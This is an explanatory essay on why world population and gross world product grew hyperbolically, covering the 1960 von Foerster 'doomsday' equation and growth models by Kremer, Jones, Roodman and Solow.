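# Why world population and output grew hyperbolically, and whether the trend can continue

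## What hyperbolic growth is, and the pattern to be explained

World population grew very slowly for most of human history, then faster, and by the 1960s it was growing at about 2 percent a year. Gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, grew in a similar way. In both cases, the growth rate tended to be higher when the total was already larger. If such a pattern continued, the total would reach infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call this growth hyperbolic because the simplest curve of this kind is a hyperbola. Population and output can't become infinite, so the pattern has to end at some point, and for population it already has.

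### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays fixed. The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026), in *News just in*, gives the usual example of well-fed bacteria, where one becomes two, then four, then eight, with the same few hours between doublings. A human population growing at a steady 1 percent a year doubles about every 70 years, whether it starts from a thousand people or a billion.

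In superexponential growth the percentage rate itself rises as the quantity gets larger. Hyperbolic growth is the case in which the growth rate is proportional to some positive power of the quantity:

growth rate = s × size^B

The constant s sets the overall pace, and B is the growth exponent. If B is 0, the growth rate does not depend on size, and growth is exponential. Any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth.

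To see where the finite date comes from, write N for the size and N₀ for its starting value. Solving the equation gives

1/N^B = 1/N₀^B − B × s × t

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero, and when it does N is infinite. Calling that date T, the solution is

N = [B × s × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

A hyperbolically growing quantity reaches infinity after a time equal to 1 divided by (B × its current growth rate). With B = 1 and current growth of 1 percent a year, that would take 100 years.

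A population of 1 million in that position reaches 2 million after 50 years, when it is growing at 2 percent a year. It reaches 4 million after another 25 years, 8 million after another 12½, and 16 million after another 6¼. Each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doubling times add up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 100. At a constant 1 percent, the population would have reached 2.7 million by then. With a smaller positive exponent, growth accelerates more gradually but still has an end date. If B = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, and the doubling times still have a finite sum.

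### The historical pattern

The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), assembled estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The early estimates are rough reconstructions. A few figures from the full series are enough to show the acceleration. The growth rates and doubling times below are averages calculated from his population figures.

| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
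|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 to 170 | 0.04% | about 1,850 years |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 170 to 425 | 0.06% | about 1,130 years |
| 1500 to 1900 | 425 to 1,625 | 0.34% | about 210 years |
| 1900 to 1990 | 1,625 to 5,333 | 1.32% | about 52 years |

If growth had been exponential, every row would show the same percentage. Kremer reads the growth rate as roughly proportional to population (B = 1) until it levelled off in recent decades. The four rows support that only loosely. Between the first row and the last, the growth rate rose about 35-fold while the typical population of the period (the geometric mean of its start and end) rose about 110-fold, which points to an exponent below 1. Without the first row, the rate rose about 22-fold and the population only 11-fold, which points to an exponent above 1.

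The acceleration was also uneven, so the tendency of larger populations to grow faster holds better over millennia than over centuries. In Kremer's table, population grew 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 500 BC and did not grow faster than that until the eleventh century AD. It stayed flat between AD 200 and 400, in the thirteenth century (the Mongol invasions), and in the first half of the seventeenth century (the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty). It shrank in the fourteenth century, during the Black Death.

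Output shows the same tendency with a smaller exponent. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, in which growth rates span five orders of magnitude. It reports a relationship between size and growth that corresponds to a B of 0.5 to 0.75. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, Andrey Korotayev fitted a curve to world output from AD 1 to 1973. The curve is equivalent to B = 0.5 and reaches infinite output on 23 July 2005.

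The output series is not independent of the population series, at least for the earlier periods. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) starts its output series at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so output grew mostly because population did. Only after that did the two diverge. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while population grew much more slowly.

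### The "doomsday" equation of 1960

The best-known hyperbolic curve for population comes from "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", which Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* on 4 November 1960. All three were in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois.

They began from the standard biological assumption that crowding slows a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and their numbers level off. People, the three engineers suggested, differ because they can communicate and combine against nature, so a larger population might be a more capable one and grow faster. To test the idea they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and found the best-fitting curve:

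population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This is the general solution given above, with B equal to 1 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01. The term in brackets is the number of years left until the formula gives an infinite population.

The exact day was a joke. The calculation gave 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. A retrospective in *Science*, quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), adds that he looked near the middle of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) already reported that he did not really expect an infinite human population.

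The equation itself was a serious fit, and anyone can check it by putting in a year.

| Year | Population from the equation | Kremer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1900 | 1.48 billion | 1.63 billion |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.33 billion |

The equation comes within 10 percent of Kremer's figures for 1900, 1960 and 1990, but is 44 percent too low for AD 1. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot reported a typical error of 7 percent, but they measured it against their own 24 estimates, while Kremer drew on later reconstructions. The curve's famous accuracy therefore depends partly on which estimates of ancient population one uses. A more recent re-examination, *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population at first grew exponentially, at a rate that works out at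 about 0.05 percent a year, and became hyperbolic only around 1700, on a curve that reaches infinity in 2030. If that is right, the 1960 equation describes the last few centuries well but the preceding millennia much less well.

For three decades after publication, the forecast did better than its critics expected. The curve implied growth of about 1.5 percent a year in 1960, but population grew 2 percent a year over the following decade and moved ahead of the curve. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-up notes in *Science* includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Brad Willms finds that population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday.

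The lead was shrinking by then, though, because a hyperbola needs ever higher growth rates. By 1994 the equation required 3 percent a year. According to Roodman, the real rate had peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and was falling. Staying on the curve would have meant a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, according to Amanda Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026). As demographers pointed out soon after the paper appeared, a six-month doubling time is biologically impossible because a pregnancy takes nine months.

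World population reached 8 billion on 15 November 2022, by the UN date cited in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. The equation gave about 45 billion for that day. Its date for infinite population was Friday 13 November 2026. The UN projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) put the total at 8.30 billion on 1 July that year, growing at 0.83 percent a year, which implies about 8.33 billion on 13 November. The equation had population passing that figure in 2004.

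Commentators disagree about what the failure means. The economist Javier Birchenall, whom Slashdot also quotes, calls it a cautionary tale about extrapolating from exceptional circumstances. Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies that the forecast was never the point, because von Foerster expected some social or biological control to hold numbers down. The 1960 text supports Rocha, since it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would have to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. No such device was built, but according to Shendruk the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960.

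Both can be right. The equation predicted the twenty-first century poorly, and Birchenall's warning applies to anyone who extends such a curve without asking what sustains the growth. But growth rates did rise enormously between the first farmers and the 1960s, and that still needs explaining even though the predicted end date was wrong.

### The Malthusian condition, nonrival ideas and the demographic transition

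Most explanations begin with the Malthusian condition, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, in which population growth absorbs any gain in income. Technology therefore determines the size of the population but not its standard of living. If farmers adopt a better plough, food becomes more plentiful, more children survive, and the population grows until the average person is about as poor as before. Korotayev writes that foraging could not have supported more than about 10 million people on Earth, and that only farming allowed the population to exceed that limit.

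Not all historians find the Malthusian trap useful for studying particular societies. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) objects that some societies, Rome above all, seem to have given ordinary people better lives than others, such as Sparta, and that the trap is a poor reason to ignore the difference. This objection is strong for any one society but weaker against an account of world population over thousands of years, which requires only that incomes rose much less than population.

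The other half of the argument is that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. A plough can work only one field at a time, but every farmer in the world can use its design at once, and inventing it takes the same effort however many of them do. If each person has a small chance of inventing something useful, a larger population will produce more inventions, and everyone who learns of them can benefit from them all.

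Together, the two form a loop in which more people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology supports more people. Korotayev illustrates the loop's strength with a population that grows from 10 million to 100 million. It has ten times as many potential inventors, working with technology that can support ten times as many people, so the number of people added each year rises about a hundredfold. The percentage growth rate therefore rises tenfold, in proportion to the population, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1.

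The demographic transition is the shift from high to low death and birth rates. It breaks the loop because richer societies then have fewer children, so greater prosperity no longer leads to faster population growth. Death rates usually fall first, and population grows very fast until birth rates follow. The world was in this fast phase when von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their curve. Growth has since slowed enough that the UN (2024) expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

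### The two questions

The loop between people and ideas may have produced the acceleration. Some researchers instead attribute it mainly to capital, schooling or institutions, and others argue that there was no long acceleration, only a single jump around the Industrial Revolution.

Whether the trend can continue depends partly on whether its cause still operates. If growth sped up because a growing population had more ideas, the demographic transition should end the acceleration, unless something else can supply the ideas that a larger population would have had. If the cause was something else, falling birth rates may matter less.

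The price of computing bears on both questions. Its long record lets us look for the date when improvement in a single technology sped up, and check whether the earlier pace was typical of industry or already matched Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The price also affects how cheaply machines could do the part of inventing that has so far depended on the number of people.

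## Theory: more people, more ideas, more people

Kremer's 1993 paper turned the loop between people and ideas into a short set of equations. In these equations, the loop doesn't speed up if new ideas become harder to find too quickly, even if people keep inventing things. That condition is easy to miss when the loop is described in words. The equations also include a slowdown in population growth once incomes are high enough for families to have fewer children.

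### Where the parts came from

The economist Simon Kuznets made the argument about inventors in *Population Change and Aggregate Output* (1960), at a time when, in his view, most writing on population growth dwelt on its dangers. If a fixed share of people are geniuses (he picked 0.05 percent for illustration) and larger fixed shares are talented or unusually able, a bigger population will contain more of each. Kuznets also expected each of them to achieve more, because discoveries in chemistry help physicists and creative work flourishes where many people are in close contact, as in large cities. He called the argument "venturesome" and made it conditional on the additional people being as well educated and equipped as everyone else. The economist Julian Simon developed the same view in books published in 1977 and 1981.

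Ester Boserup had proposed a different link in 1965, that people adopt new techniques when their numbers outgrow what the old ones can feed. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee combined this idea with Malthus's limit on population and obtained accelerating growth. Kremer's basic model resembles Lee's, but he doubted that need was the motive for invention. If it were, people should have put less effort into inventing as they grew richer, whereas over most of history income and the pace of invention rose together. In Kremer's model, a larger population produces more ideas even if nobody is under pressure.

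The economist Paul Romer explained that population size matters because ideas are nonrival. Roodman quotes his example of iron oxide, which people could once use only as a pigment and later put on plastic tape to record video. Only the instructions for using it had changed. By the early 1990s nonrival ideas were standard in growth theory, but economists usually dismissed the corollary, that larger populations should progress faster, as contrary to the evidence. Kremer took it literally and applied it to a million years of history.

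### The simple model

The model starts with how much people can produce:

Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land. Land is fixed, so Kremer sets T to 1, which leaves Y = A × p^α. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so each extra person on the same land adds less output than the last. Kremer mostly uses α = 2/3, which makes land's share of output one-third. Doubling the population then raises output by 59 percent and cuts income per person by 21 percent.

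Income per person is output divided by population:

y = A × p^(α−1)

The Malthusian condition says that population rises whenever income is above a certain level, ȳ, and falls whenever income is below it. That level need not be bare physical survival, and it can differ between societies with different customs about marriage and children. In the simple version population adjusts at once, so income always equals ȳ. Rearranging gives the population that a given technology can support:

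p = (A ÷ ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 2/3 the outer exponent is 3, so technology that is twice as good supports eight times as many people at the same income. In terms of growth rates,

population growth = technology growth ÷ (1 − α)

which makes population growth three times as fast as technology growth. Very slow progress was therefore enough to support the population growth of the past. Between AD 1 and 1500, when world population grew two and a half times, technology in this sense need only have improved by about 36 percent.

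The remaining equation describes invention. If everyone has the same chance of a useful idea, and each idea improves technology by a given percentage, then

technology growth = g × p

where g is research productivity per person. Putting the last two equations together gives

population growth = [g ÷ (1 − α)] × p

This is the hyperbolic equation from the previous section, with a growth exponent B of 1. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes the model as a very convincing explanation of why population followed this pattern for most of history. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially. With no invention (g = 0), population would level off, as a fruit fly population does in a bottle.

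The p in the invention equation counts everyone whose ideas can eventually reach a society, so the model does not predict that populous countries will be rich. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but had the skills and institutions to use inventions from all over the world.

China and India raise a harder problem, because both had enormous populations but low research productivity when Kremer was writing. Crowding makes people poorer, and poverty may make them less inventive, so extra people might reduce the total number of inventions. Kremer calculates that if population rises for some outside reason while technology stays the same, invention slows only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Once he adds capital to the model and reduces land's share to a tenth, it has to rise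 faster than the seventh power. But over the long run, population in the model grows because technology has improved, so income stays the same and people are no less inventive.

### When ideas become harder to find

The simple model assumes that a given number of people will improve technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. The economist Charles Jones objected in 1992 that this assumption was arbitrary and did not fit the postwar decades, when population grew but productivity growth stayed level or fell. Kremer therefore adopted Jones's more general equation for the yearly improvement in technology:

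dA/dt = g × p^ψ × A^φ

The exponent ψ measures the returns to researchers. If ψ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. ψ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work and higher if they help each other enough. The exponent φ measures the returns to past ideas. If φ is 1, a constant population increases the stock of ideas by the same percentage each year. If φ is 0, it adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the growing total. If φ is below 0, past discoveries make new ones harder.

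Dividing both sides by A turns this into a growth rate:

technology growth = g × p^ψ × A^(φ−1)

Under the Malthusian condition, A is proportional to p^(1−α). Substituting that for A, and remembering that population growth is proportional to technology growth, gives

population growth ∝ p^(ψ − (1−φ)(1−α))

The growth exponent is therefore B = ψ − (1 − φ)(1 − α), and growth accelerates only if B is positive. The first term is the gain from having more people, and the second is the drag from ideas becoming harder to find. The factor 1 − α reduces this drag. With α = 2/3, a population ten times as large needs technology only 2.15 times as good, so the supply of inventors grows much faster than the stock of ideas they must improve on.

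| Returns to researchers (ψ) | Returns to past ideas (φ) | Growth exponent (B), with α = 2/3 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the simple model |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | each person adds a fixed amount to technology |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.42 | the same, with some duplicated effort |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | exponential growth, no acceleration |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | ideas breed ideas, and people play no part |

If progress is proportional to the number of people, growth keeps accelerating as long as φ is above −2. That limit depends on land's share of output. If land's share is 0.1 and capital adjusts to match, the limit is −9. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, finds that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data. This is a real weakness, although the criticism depends on the modern value also having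 held for ancient farmers.

In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) derives the same condition from a model in which people choose how many children to have. He describes it as a race between technical progress and diminishing returns from a fixed supply of land. If progress is too slow to outpace diminishing returns, technology still improves forever and population still grows without limit, but the average person never becomes richer. So the condition for accelerating population growth is also the condition for an industrial revolution.

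Economists disagree about ψ. Kuznets expected increasing returns. Jones assumes ψ is 3/4, because many people would have the same idea if the population suddenly doubled. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, cites recent evidence of diminishing returns but suspects that the relationship is S-shaped, with collaboration mattering more in small populations and duplication mattering more in large ones. If so, ψ was higher in the distant past than it is now, and the acceleration should have weakened as population grew.

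Kuruc also considers the effect of a larger population when ψ is exactly 1 and a constant share of people do research. Technology then depends only on the total number of person-years lived so far. The economist Edmund Phelps wrote that he would not halve the population of the past, for fear of losing Mozart. Kuruc answers that halving it would only have delayed someone like Mozart, and that half as many people would have lived through each year without him. On this account, a larger population speeds up progress but does not make any given life richer. The argument matters a good deal for modern population policy, but Kremer's loop still holds because it depends only on the faster pace.

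### Kremer's values for φ and ψ

The historical record alone can't settle both exponents. If population growth has been proportional to population, as Kremer's regressions suggest, then

ψ − (1 − φ)(1 − α) = 1

and many pairs of values satisfy that, including the last row of the table, where people contribute nothing. Kremer needed another equation, and Robert Lucas suggested taking it from modern growth.

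In recent times technology has grown at a fairly steady rate while population has grown too. The general research equation allows this only if the gain from extra people exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. For population growing at a constant rate n, that means

technology growth = ψ × n ÷ (1 − φ)

Kremer takes technology growth to be 2 percent a year and population growth in the research-intensive countries to be 1 percent, so ψ = 2 × (1 − φ). Putting this into the historical equation, with α = 2/3, gives

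2 × (1 − φ) − (1 − φ)/3 = 1

so 1 − φ is 3/5. That makes φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5. Past ideas help new research, though not enough to keep growth constant without more people, and doubling the population slightly more than doubles the progress.

The result depends heavily on the historical exponent. With B = 0.5, at the low end of the range for world output, the same calculation gives φ = 0.7 and ψ = 0.6. These values imply diminishing returns to researchers, which fits the evidence Kuruc cites much better. The calculation also assumes that the postwar economy had settled into steady growth, which Kremer was unsure about.

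Kremer uses modern growth rates to argue against the explanation that technology accelerated on its own, independently of population. For technology to have done so at the historical pace, φ would have to be 4, which means that doubling the level of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the postwar period without any comparable rise in its growth rate.

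He extends this to any φ above 1. The growth rate of technology would then rise faster and faster, even if population stayed constant. By his figures, growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century. It should then have risen by more than another 1.5 percentage points in the twentieth, to above 3.5 percent, but it did not. If technology had been growing at 2 percent a year in 1900, with φ = 1.5 and a constant population, its growth rate would have reached infinity in 2000.

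This is good evidence about the last two centuries but weaker evidence about earlier periods. Perhaps φ was high until recently and then fell. Kremer finds that implausible, because systematic science should have made one discovery more likely to lead to another. But to explain some of the data, he suggests that clusters of related inventions may have made φ high during the Industrial Revolution and when people in the Americas discovered farming. If φ can rise for a while, population need not have driven every acceleration.

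### How the model ends its own acceleration

If population adjusted instantly, it would become infinite on a finite date. Kremer's full model instead limits how fast population can grow, depending on income. Population shrinks when people are very poor, holds steady at an income of ȳ, grows faster as income rises to a threshold, y*, and grows more slowly as income rises further.

At first the full model behaves almost like the simple one. Technology improves very slowly, and a slight rise in income above ȳ produces enough extra children to absorb the gain. But a larger population invents faster, so population has to grow faster to keep up with technology, which requires slightly higher income. Income therefore rises slowly along with the population growth rate.

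Eventually technology grows too fast for population to keep up. With α = 2/3, population must grow three times as fast as technology to hold income steady. Even at its 1968 peak of 2.1 percent a year, population growth could offset technology growth of only 0.7 percent. Technology growth of 2 percent would require population to grow 6 percent a year, doubling every 12 years. When population can't keep up, income rises faster, passes y*, and population growth begins to fall. Kremer could not solve the two equations exactly, but he uses a diagram of their possible paths to show that, for reasonable values, every starting point leads to this outcome.

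The model therefore predicts that population growth will slow because people become richer, even without famine or environmental collapse. This is a large advantage over the 1960 doomsday equation, which could not explain a slowdown. However, Kremer assumed the fall in fertility rather than deriving it. He based the assumption on evidence that richer people have fewer children and on existing theories of why, such as the higher value of women's time and the cost of education.

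In Jones's model, people divide their time between work and raising children. When wages are low, a raise helps people afford necessities, so they have more children. When wages are high, a raise mainly increases the earnings they lose by spending time on children, so they have fewer. Death rates fall as consumption rises. The model explains the turn in population growth through people's choices, but Jones still has to select preferences that produce it. He fits them to six combinations of income and population growth. Three of these are rough guesses, including zero population growth at an income of $50,000 per person in 1990 dollars.

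Slower population growth does not slow technological progress immediately. If φ is 1, the growth rate of technology keeps rising as long as population does. If φ is below 1, the growth rate probably rises for a while, because earlier population growth takes time to have its full effect, and then settles at a level proportional to population growth. If population stops growing, it falls gradually towards zero. With Kremer's φ of 2/5, a constant population and a constant share of people inventing, technology growth of 2 percent a year would fall to 1 percent in about 83 years. Technology would still improve without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year.

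After a shock, population and income can move in opposite directions for a century and still rise together over millennia. Jones notes that after the Black Death the survivors had more land each, so wages rose, while the smaller population produced fewer ideas. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, points out that a shock to technology in Kremer's model returns growth to the rate it had when the population was last that small. A population that suffers such shocks often enough may never become large. Collins and his co-authors add inherited traits that make people more inventive, which evolve faster in a larger population because it has more mutations. Those traits survive a crash, so each recovery is quicker than the last. By the time population explodes, though, further evolution contributes almost nothing to the acceleration.

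### What the model leaves out

The invention equation relates population to the amount of progress but doesn't describe how people invent things. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018) calls the mechanism "vague or unspecified", both in this equation and in later growth models, including those in which schooling or research spending drives technology. A vague mechanism can still be right, but the vagueness makes it hard to predict when the equation should fail.

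Garfinkel illustrates the problem by imagining the world of 10,000 BC enlarged until it held as many foragers as there were people in 2020, with nothing else changed. If ideas become even slightly harder to find as technology advances, the model implies that these foragers would soon innovate faster than people do today. With φ = 2/5, an equally large population with one-tenth of today's technology would improve it about four times as fast, in percentage terms, as people do today. Kremer could reply that research productivity per person, g, need not be the same for foragers as for modern engineers. That is surely true, but then a rise in g could explain some of the acceleration that Kremer attributes to population.

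The theory also leaves out energy. Garfinkel notes that before fossil fuels, almost all useful energy came from plants that people ate, fed to animals or burned. Water wheels helped only where there was a river, because nobody could store or transmit their power. On this view, coal removed a limit that more inventors working with wood and muscle could not have raised very far. The steam engine was itself an idea, as a defender of the loop can point out, but it was valuable because there was coal to burn, and the number of inventors had no effect on whether the coal was there.

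Resources can also run out, and Kremer acknowledges that his model has neither exhaustible resources nor an upper limit to technology. Roodman added resources to a related model, in which they renew slowly and economic activity uses them up. In his simulation, output takes off about a thousand years sooner than without them, then collapses as they are depleted. He does not offer this as a forecast, since real people would change their behaviour as resources became scarce.

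Garfinkel also doubts that invention drove most growth in farming societies. His main example is China between AD 200 and 1800. As he remembers one economic history, much of the growth there came from fast-ripening rice imported from Champa (in present-day Vietnam), crops from the Americas, terraced hills, drained marshes and wider markets. The new crops fit the model reasonably well, since someone had to domesticate them and they spread as nonrival ideas should. Draining a marsh with known methods, however, adds land, which the model holds fixed, and lets population grow without any new idea. More people can drain more marshes, but that gives roughly exponential growth at best, and only until the marshes run out.

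The broadest objection concerns institutions and culture. Garfinkel doubts that growth was faster in 1950 than in 10,000 BC mainly because more people were alive to have ideas. Jones is a leading advocate of the loop, but his simulation gives Garfinkel some support. In it, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. Population accounts for a factor of 108, help from earlier discoveries for a factor of 4, and better rewards for inventors, through property rights in a broad sense, for the remaining factor of 245. Jones introduced changes in property rights partly to make the simulation match the population record exactly, so the 245 is only as reliable as the rest of his model, but he still needed something besides population to reproduce history.

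Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, replied that economists normally use "technology" for anything that affects how much a society produces from given inputs, so A already includes institutions and culture. He added that these too might improve faster with more people, because more societies try different arrangements and set examples for others, and because inventions such as the printing press prompt institutional change. Garfinkel was not persuaded that institutions develop by accumulating ideas, and thought deeper structural forces shaped them.

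Roodman is right about the definition, but it makes the invention equation harder to defend, because the equation then implies that laws and customs improve with the number of people in the way that ploughs do. Knowing about a better institution is often not enough to acquire it. Garfinkel mentions that South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of the North's history, yet the North has not adopted the South's institutions, which are well known.

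## Theory: capital, schooling and institutions in models of takeoff

Kremer's model describes a feedback loop between population and ideas, and leaves out machines, buildings and schooling. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, focuses on machines and buildings and produces steady growth. Growth is steady because the model assumes that technology and labour grow at constant rates set outside it. Without those two assumptions, very similar equations produce acceleration much like that in Kremer's model.

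### Solow's steady growth

A simple version of the model is

Y = A × K^(1−α) × L^α

Y is output and A is technology, as before. L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), and α is again about 2/3. Capital takes the place that land had in Kremer's equation, but people can make more capital by saving part of their output.

If output grows faster than capital, each year's saving adds a larger percentage to the capital stock, so capital speeds up. If capital grows faster than output, saving adds a smaller percentage while equipment keeps wearing out, so capital slows down. Eventually both grow at the same rate, which works out at

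output growth = technology growth ÷ α + labour growth

If technology and labour each grow by 1 percent a year, output grows by 2.5 percent. A country that starts saving more will grow faster for a time and end up richer, but its growth rate will return to 2.5 percent.

Both terms on the right come from outside the model. Solow assumed that technology and labour grow at constant rates, so, as Roodman points out, he in effect built constant growth into the model. This simplification is reasonable over a few decades but hard to defend over ten thousand years, because it implies that a society's output has no effect on how much it invents or how many people it can support.

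### When output feeds every input

Roodman therefore treats labour and technology like capital, with part of output going into each. His example has four inputs: labour, capital, human capital (the skills people gain from education) and technology. Output and all four inputs start at 1.

Over the first generation, the economy adds 1 unit to every input. Doubling labour, capital and human capital is like building a second copy of the economy, so it doubles output. Doubling technology as well doubles output again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains 4 units, rising from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by 3 × 3, from 4 to 36. The table adds another generation and compares this economy with one whose technology never improves.

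| Generation | Level of each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Output grows exponentially, doubling every generation, if technology stays fixed, but it grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold if technology improves. If the economy reinvested continuously, its growth rate would be proportional to the square root of output, so the growth exponent B would be 0.5, the same as in Korotayev's curve for world output. The match is suggestive, but Roodman chose the example's numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

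The example also assumes that a given amount of research spending always adds the same amount to technology. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, derives a more general test, in which each input that grows with output contributes to a total. Growth tends to explode if the total is above 1, but if it is below 1, growth can settle at a steady rate that depends on inputs from outside the model, as in Solow's model.

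The contributions depend on how much each input matters in production and on φ, the returns to past ideas. Roodman's φ describes what a given amount of research spending achieves, where Kremer's described a given number of people. He uses −0.5 as an illustration and derives a much more pessimistic −3 from American data for 1930–2015. Putting both values into his formula, with his illustrative weights for the inputs, gives these totals:

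| Inputs that grow with output | Total if φ = −0.5 | Total if φ = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, capital, human capital and population | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| Technology, capital and human capital | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| Technology and capital | 0.97 | 0.55 |

With all four inputs in the loop, the total stays above 1 for any φ above −9, the same limit as in Kremer's model when land's share is a tenth. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find without stopping the acceleration. The demographic transition matters more, because it takes population out of the loop. Capital and schooling can make up for that loss if φ is −0.5, but not if it is −3.

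Roodman's model partly allows for falling fertility. As technology advances, families put less of their output into having children and more into educating them, and the two effects roughly cancel out. But this assumes that human capital can keep doubling. A person can spend only so many years in education, so once population stops growing, human capital probably can't grow without limit either. The last row then applies, and the total is below 1 at both values of φ, unless machines can replace the missing people.

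The full model is also very sensitive to its starting values. In one simulation, population starts at 1 and the other inputs at 0.03117. Population falls for about 500 years, the economy then barely changes for a long time, and output explodes around 1800. If the other inputs start at 0.03107 instead, about 0.3 percent lower, depreciation outpaces investment and the economy shrinks forever. Roodman picked the higher value to get a takeoff around 1800, so the date isn't evidence for the model. The simulation does show that one unchanging set of equations can produce both a long period of little change and a sudden takeoff.

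The last two centuries fit Solow's model better. By Roodman's figures, American income per person has grown steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 percent a year. Roodman replies that nobody has a simple theory of why growth should be steady. Jones has suggested that population growth is the underlying source, but American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, and income growth did not fall with it. This weakens the usual explanation, but two hundred years of steady growth in a leading economy are still evidence against a model in which steady growth almost never happens.

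### Delay and depletion

Solow joked that output in models of this kind passes any limit "before Christmas". Roodman replies that inventions take time to spread, and that such delays prevent output from becoming infinite. In his example, an economy that reinvests once a generation has finite output after any number of generations, although output soon becomes enormous. If the same economy reinvested continuously, output would become infinite at the end of the first generation, when output in the economy with delays is only 4.

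Whether a model predicts infinite growth by a finite date also depends on the exact form of its equations. In Ronald Lee's 1988 model, growth accelerates forever but never reaches infinity. The prediction of a finite end date is therefore much more fragile than the prediction of acceleration.

Depletion of natural resources could stop the acceleration. Roodman's basic model holds resources fixed, which slows growth but does not prevent an explosion. In his depletion simulation, resources renew at 0.1 percent a year, and each unit of output uses up a hundredth of a unit. Once output exceeds a tenth of the stock, the economy uses resources faster than they renew. By then output is growing explosively, so the stock runs out quickly and output falls to zero.

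The collapse is this complete because of the model's assumptions about resources. They have little weight in production, so with other inputs fixed, even a thousandfold fall in the stock only halves output. But production is impossible without any resources, and each unit of output uses up the same amount of them, however scarce they are. Even so, the simulation shows that a model can produce thousands of years of accelerating growth without predicting infinite output.

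### Better rewards for inventors

Jones (2001) keeps the loop between people and ideas but adds institutions. In his model, inventors receive a share of output through patents, prizes, patrons or any other arrangement that lets them profit from their work. People move between inventing and ordinary production until both pay equally well, so the share of workers who invent equals the share of output that inventors receive. Jones does not explain what determines the inventors' share of output.

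Even with inventors' share fixed at 0.5 percent, Jones's simulation produces thousands of years of very slow growth and then a sharp rise around the time of the Industrial Revolution. Growth takes off because the growing population eventually produces ideas faster than additional people can use up the gains. But the simulated population is too large throughout, so Jones calculates the share needed in each period to match Kremer's population figures exactly. Where population fell or grew too slowly for even a share of zero to fit, he adds a temporary drop in productivity.

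The resulting share is about 0.4 percent in the nineteenth century and 5 percent in the twentieth. When he holds the share at its nineteenth-century level, the takeoff comes more than 300 years later. In his model, an industrial revolution was bound to happen, but its timing depended on this share.

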